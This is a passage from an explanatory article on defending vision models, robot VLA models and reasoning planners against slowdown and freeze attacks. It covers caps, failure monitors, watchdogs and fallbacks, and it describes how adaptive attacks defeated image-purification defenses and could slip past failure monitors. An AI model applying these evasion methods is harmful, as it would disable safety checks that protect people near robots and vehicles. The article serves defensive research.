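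Unlike a detector, a hard cap also doesn't need to recognize an attack. The ReasoningBomb attack got past three detectors in 98.4 to 99.8 percent of cases. However, a cap cuts off legitimate work that exceeds it. Choosing a cap is easier for a road camera than for a planner, because only a limited number of vehicles fit in a picture, while nobody knows how much reasoning the next request will need.

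### A cap has to come before the expensive step

Limiting how many results a step returns doesn't necessarily reduce the work of producing them. For example, the 10-box limit in the re-test described earlier took effect only after non-maximum suppression. If 8,000 boxes enter that step, comparing every pair takes about 32 million comparisons, whether the software then returns 300 boxes or 10. Admitting only the 1,000 boxes with the highest confidence scores reduces the maximum to about 500,000 comparisons.

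Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit what enters a step, from emission caps, which limit what leaves it. An emission cap can save work if the step stops as soon as it has enough results. Non-maximum suppression could stop early because it keeps boxes one at a time, in order of confidence. If it stopped after keeping 10 of 8,000 boxes, it would have made at most about 80,000 comparisons. But the common software in that re-test computes the full list before shortening it.

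A language model performs one step of computation for each output token, so a cap on output also limits the computation for generating text, but not for processing a long prompt.

Time caps can cause missed detections. Ultralytics, the software that runs many YOLO detectors, abandons the remaining images in a batch when its time runs out, so a car would get no detections for those images instead of late ones.

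### TrackShield on vehicle hardware

In their survey, Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of how much an admission cap speeds up non-maximum suppression under attack. The best evidence comes from the next stage, the tracker, which the SlowTrack attack fills with false objects. *TrackShield* presents a defense that runs inside the tracker and tests it on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots. Gu led both the TrackShield study and the survey, so the survey's favorable account of TrackShield isn't independent.

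The tracker matches remembered objects, called tracks, with new boxes in three rounds, and TrackShield limits how many of each can enter a round. The limits come from harmless video, where 99 percent of images stayed within them. In the main test, they allowed 24 tracks and 20 boxes in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore considered at most 564 pairs per image (480 + 76 + 8). Without these limits, 1,678 tracks and 500 boxes could form about 839,000 pairs.

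Two more measures start only when the tracker's workload looks abnormal. One admits at most 15 new tracks per image. The other deletes tracks with at least two of three warning signs: very recent creation, few matched boxes and low confidence.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time (ms) | Images over 50 ms in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 20.5 | 3.27 | 0.0 |
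| Attack, no defense | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 100 |
| Attack, only the two extra measures | 365.0 | 44.18 | 100 |
| Attack, only the admission caps | 489.7 | 12.62 | 79.6 |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7 |

The admission caps alone made tracking about 11 times faster under attack, but most images still missed the 50-millisecond deadline. That deadline is fairly generous. The more usual one is 33 milliseconds, which the system exceeded even on harmless video.

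In normal driving, TrackShield added about a millisecond per image and lowered a standard accuracy score only slightly, from 57.57 to 56.51. But with a more sensitive alarm setting, it deleted so many real tracks that the score dropped to 17.43 without any attack.

Under attack, the defended tracker produced output on time but missed almost every real object. In a separate accuracy test on 400 images, it missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects, while the undefended tracker missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones. A driving program that received the defended tracker's output might treat the road as nearly empty and keep going. *TrackShield* argues that timely output at least gives other software a chance to respond. That software would need a warning of the attack, which TrackShield's alarm could provide. The alarm was active on 94.8 percent of attacked images and 5.2 percent of harmless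 ones.

The caps also protect only the stages that come after them. TrackShield cut the average tracking time from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds on another tracker, which compares the appearance of objects before matching them. Comparing appearances took 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds. The tests used attack images made for the undefended system, but an attacker who planned for TrackShield might target an unprotected stage like this one.

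### What other caps throw away

TrackFlood also tests a simpler cap on how many objects the detector passes to the tracker. With one detector, the cap almost eliminated the slowdown but let through only 42 percent of the objects detected in harmless images. The slowdown without the cap was at most 17 percent, so many operators would probably rather accept it than lose that many objects.

Caps on a shared resource can turn away legitimate users. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack on a cloud model from hundreds of accounts. Limits on each account did little because every account sent only a few requests. A single limit shared by all unverified accounts cut the delay for the slowest 1 percent of served legitimate requests from 1,738 to 85 milliseconds. But it refused 52.1 percent of the cloud requests from legitimate users with unverified accounts, compared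 with 0.8 percent with no defense.

### A frozen robot can look healthy

Software can easily detect that an arm isn't moving, but healthy arms also stand still. They may be pausing between action chunks, like the robot Chen describes, or they may have finished or be waiting for a person. Wang and colleagues pointed out that people nearby can easily mistake a frozen robot for a healthy one that is standing still.

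Several monitors are designed to predict failure from the VLA's internal signals. *SAFE* (2025) builds on the finding that these signals look similar across tasks when a model is failing. A small program turns them into a failure score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a similar score to find when a failure begins, which could be used to set how far back a robot goes before trying again.

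Both set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting errors. The developers collect scores from successful runs and choose a threshold that, for example, only 5 percent of those runs cross. If later successful runs resemble the earlier ones, about 5 percent of them should cause a false alarm. The method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures, and an attacker might find an image that freezes the robot while keeping the score low.

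Some monitors check whether the robot's plans agree with each other. A VLA usually makes a new plan before it has finished carrying out the old one, so the two overlap, and large differences between them suggest that the model's output is unreliable. A frozen robot could pass this test because every plan is to do nothing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) therefore also measures how far the model's internal signals are from those it produces on its training data, to catch failures in which the actions look consistent. Sentinel, an earlier monitor described in *VLA-Scope* (2026), combines the consistency check with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. A progress check seems the most promising for detecting freezes, although the judging model might receive the same altered image.

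Even a correct alarm may not reveal what went wrong. In tests on a physical robot, the monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) identified the right kind of failure in 54.3 to 57.2 percent of cases on familiar tasks, but in only 13.2 to 21.7 percent on unfamiliar ones, where random guessing would have scored 20 percent. A robot that chose its recovery action based on such a diagnosis would often choose the wrong one.

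A simpler monitor might work for VLAs with a freeze token. The robot's software could count how often the model ends its output before planning any movement and check whether the task is complete. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Catching a loop before it repeats

A program that looks for repeated text can stop a looping model, but only after the model has started to repeat itself. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents RADAR, a monitor that tries to detect the problem earlier. It distinguishes four states: answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much, and looping.

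RADAR detects signs of looping in the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. It measures how much attention goes to the user's prompt, and how similarly the model attends to the same words in the prompt and in its own output. A small classifier combines these measurements with the length of the output. Across five reasoning models, it averaged 89.8 percent on micro-F1, a measure of correct classification. Warning signs appeared before the repetition began, and adjusting the model's attention when RADAR detected them lowered the share of looping answers by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

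RADAR isn't ready for robots. It needs access to the model's internal attention values, which commercial APIs usually don't provide. When used to correct the model, it checks only when the combined length of prompt and output reaches a power of two, such as 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. A planner with a 1,100-token prompt would get its first check after 948 tokens of output, or about 19 seconds at 50 tokens per second. A robot would need more frequent checks or a hard cap on output in addition to RADAR.

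### Cleaning the image or training the model

Two common defenses try to make the attack fail. Purification processes an image to remove hostile changes, and adversarial training trains a model on attacked examples. Gu and colleagues point out that researchers have tested many of these methods only against attacks that cause wrong outputs. The table shows what the tests covered.

| Defense | What the attack did in the test | Result |
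|---|---|---|
| Resizing the image | Slowed a detector's removal of duplicate boxes | Time for that step fell by 90.18 percent |
| Adversarial training of a detector | Slowed the detector | Speed rose from 13 to 43 images per second |
| DefQ, a modified form of JPEG compression | Kept image classifiers from stopping early on easy images | At least 85 percent of images stopped early again |
| Adversarial training of a text classifier | Kept the classifier from stopping early | Normal speed returned; accuracy on harmless text fell by 8 to 18 points |
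| Removing printed patches from an image | Caused wrong outputs | No test against slowdown |
| Latent-diffusion purification for VLMs | Caused wrong outputs | No test against slowdown |

None of the defenses in the survey had been tested against an attack that freezes a VLA. In the tests where defenses against slowdown succeeded, the attackers did not adapt to the defense, and *GateDrain* shows how much such adaptation can matter.

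In that study, the attack raised the share of test images that a small local model sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 percent. The study then tested twelve ways of processing the images first, including JPEG compression, added noise, blurring filters and random resizing. Against the original attack, the best of them lowered the share only to 85.6 percent.

The attacker then took the processing into account. For random changes, the attack averaged its calculations over eight random versions. For steps that don't allow an exact gradient, such as JPEG compression, it calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. The share of images sent to the cloud returned to at least 99.8 percent for all twelve defenses. The processing also lowered the small model's accuracy on harmless images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of them sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

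This experiment involved image classification rather than robots, and the attacker altered digital images directly. It still gives a good reason not to rely on a filter that has only been shown to stop an existing attack. A cap still limits the work when the attacker knows about it.

### Watchdogs, backups and people

A watchdog timer counts down to zero unless the main program keeps resetting it. If it reaches zero, separate software or a circuit takes over. This works well when a model is stuck in a long calculation, but a frozen VLA can still answer every request promptly with "no movement". If each answer resets the timer, it never reaches zero. The same happens if a planner resets it each time it acknowledges a false warning. A better design would reset the timer only when the task advances and allow more time for steps that are normally slow.

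When the watchdog timer expires, a simpler backup controller can take over, such as one that follows a recorded path or uses fixed rules instead of a language model. In *GateDrain*, the backup is the small model's answer, which is already available when the cloud refuses a request. The service continues, but the estimated accuracy for all legitimate users falls from 89.7 to 85.5 percent.

That estimate assumes harmless images. On attacked images, the small model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 28.8 percent, so a robot whose camera was under attack would get mostly wrong answers from this backup. A good backup should use different inputs, such as a laser scanner or the arm's joint sensors.

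A human operator can recognize an absurd sign or a robot that has stopped for no reason, but operators are slow and there are few of them. If an attack stops 100 robots at once and five operators need two minutes for each, the last robot waits 40 minutes. Waymo's staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut. Companies could reserve some operators for urgent cases and let robots with a safe backup wait longer.

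### When stopping is what the attacker wants

A fallback policy that always stops the robot can turn a small delay into a long outage. If a one-second delay triggers a stop that takes a person ten minutes to clear, the outage lasts 600 times as long as the delay. Gu and colleagues cite a similar problem with programs that check a model's answer and decline to answer if it is unreliable. An attacker can trigger those refusals on purpose.

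It's usually better to respond in stages. The robot can first slow down or use its backup, then stop safely if the problem continues, and call a person only if it can't resume by itself. The details depend on the machine, and the table gives plausible designs, but apparently no one has compared them with each other under attack.

| Machine | Immediate fallback | Why it can't last | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
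| Robot arm | Hold the current position | The arm may be holding something hot or pressing against a person | Release the pressure, put the load down and move back along a known path |
| Drone | Hover with the ordinary flight controller | The battery runs down | Fly to a stored landing site, with separate sensors to check the ground |
| Car | Keep its lane and distance with a simpler controller | The simpler controller can't handle every junction or obstacle | Leave the traffic lanes and stop |

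A robot arm is the easiest case, because it can usually hold still until the model recovers. A drone can wait only as long as its battery allows. With 12 minutes of battery left, a 5-minute flight to the landing site and a 2-minute reserve, it can hover for at most 5 minutes. It also shouldn't rely on the affected model to choose where to land, because a misleading sign could influence the choice.

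A car has the least time to respond. At 100 kilometers per hour, it travels about 156 meters during a 5.6-second delay like the one in the planner example. The simpler controller therefore has to be running before the planner fails. Stopping immediately in the lane could endanger passengers, as it did in Wuhan.

Staying put can also prolong an attack, because the camera keeps showing the same scene. If the safety sensors show that the space is clear, a small preprogrammed movement might change the picture enough to end the freeze. Moving probably wouldn't help against an attacker who can alter every new camera image.
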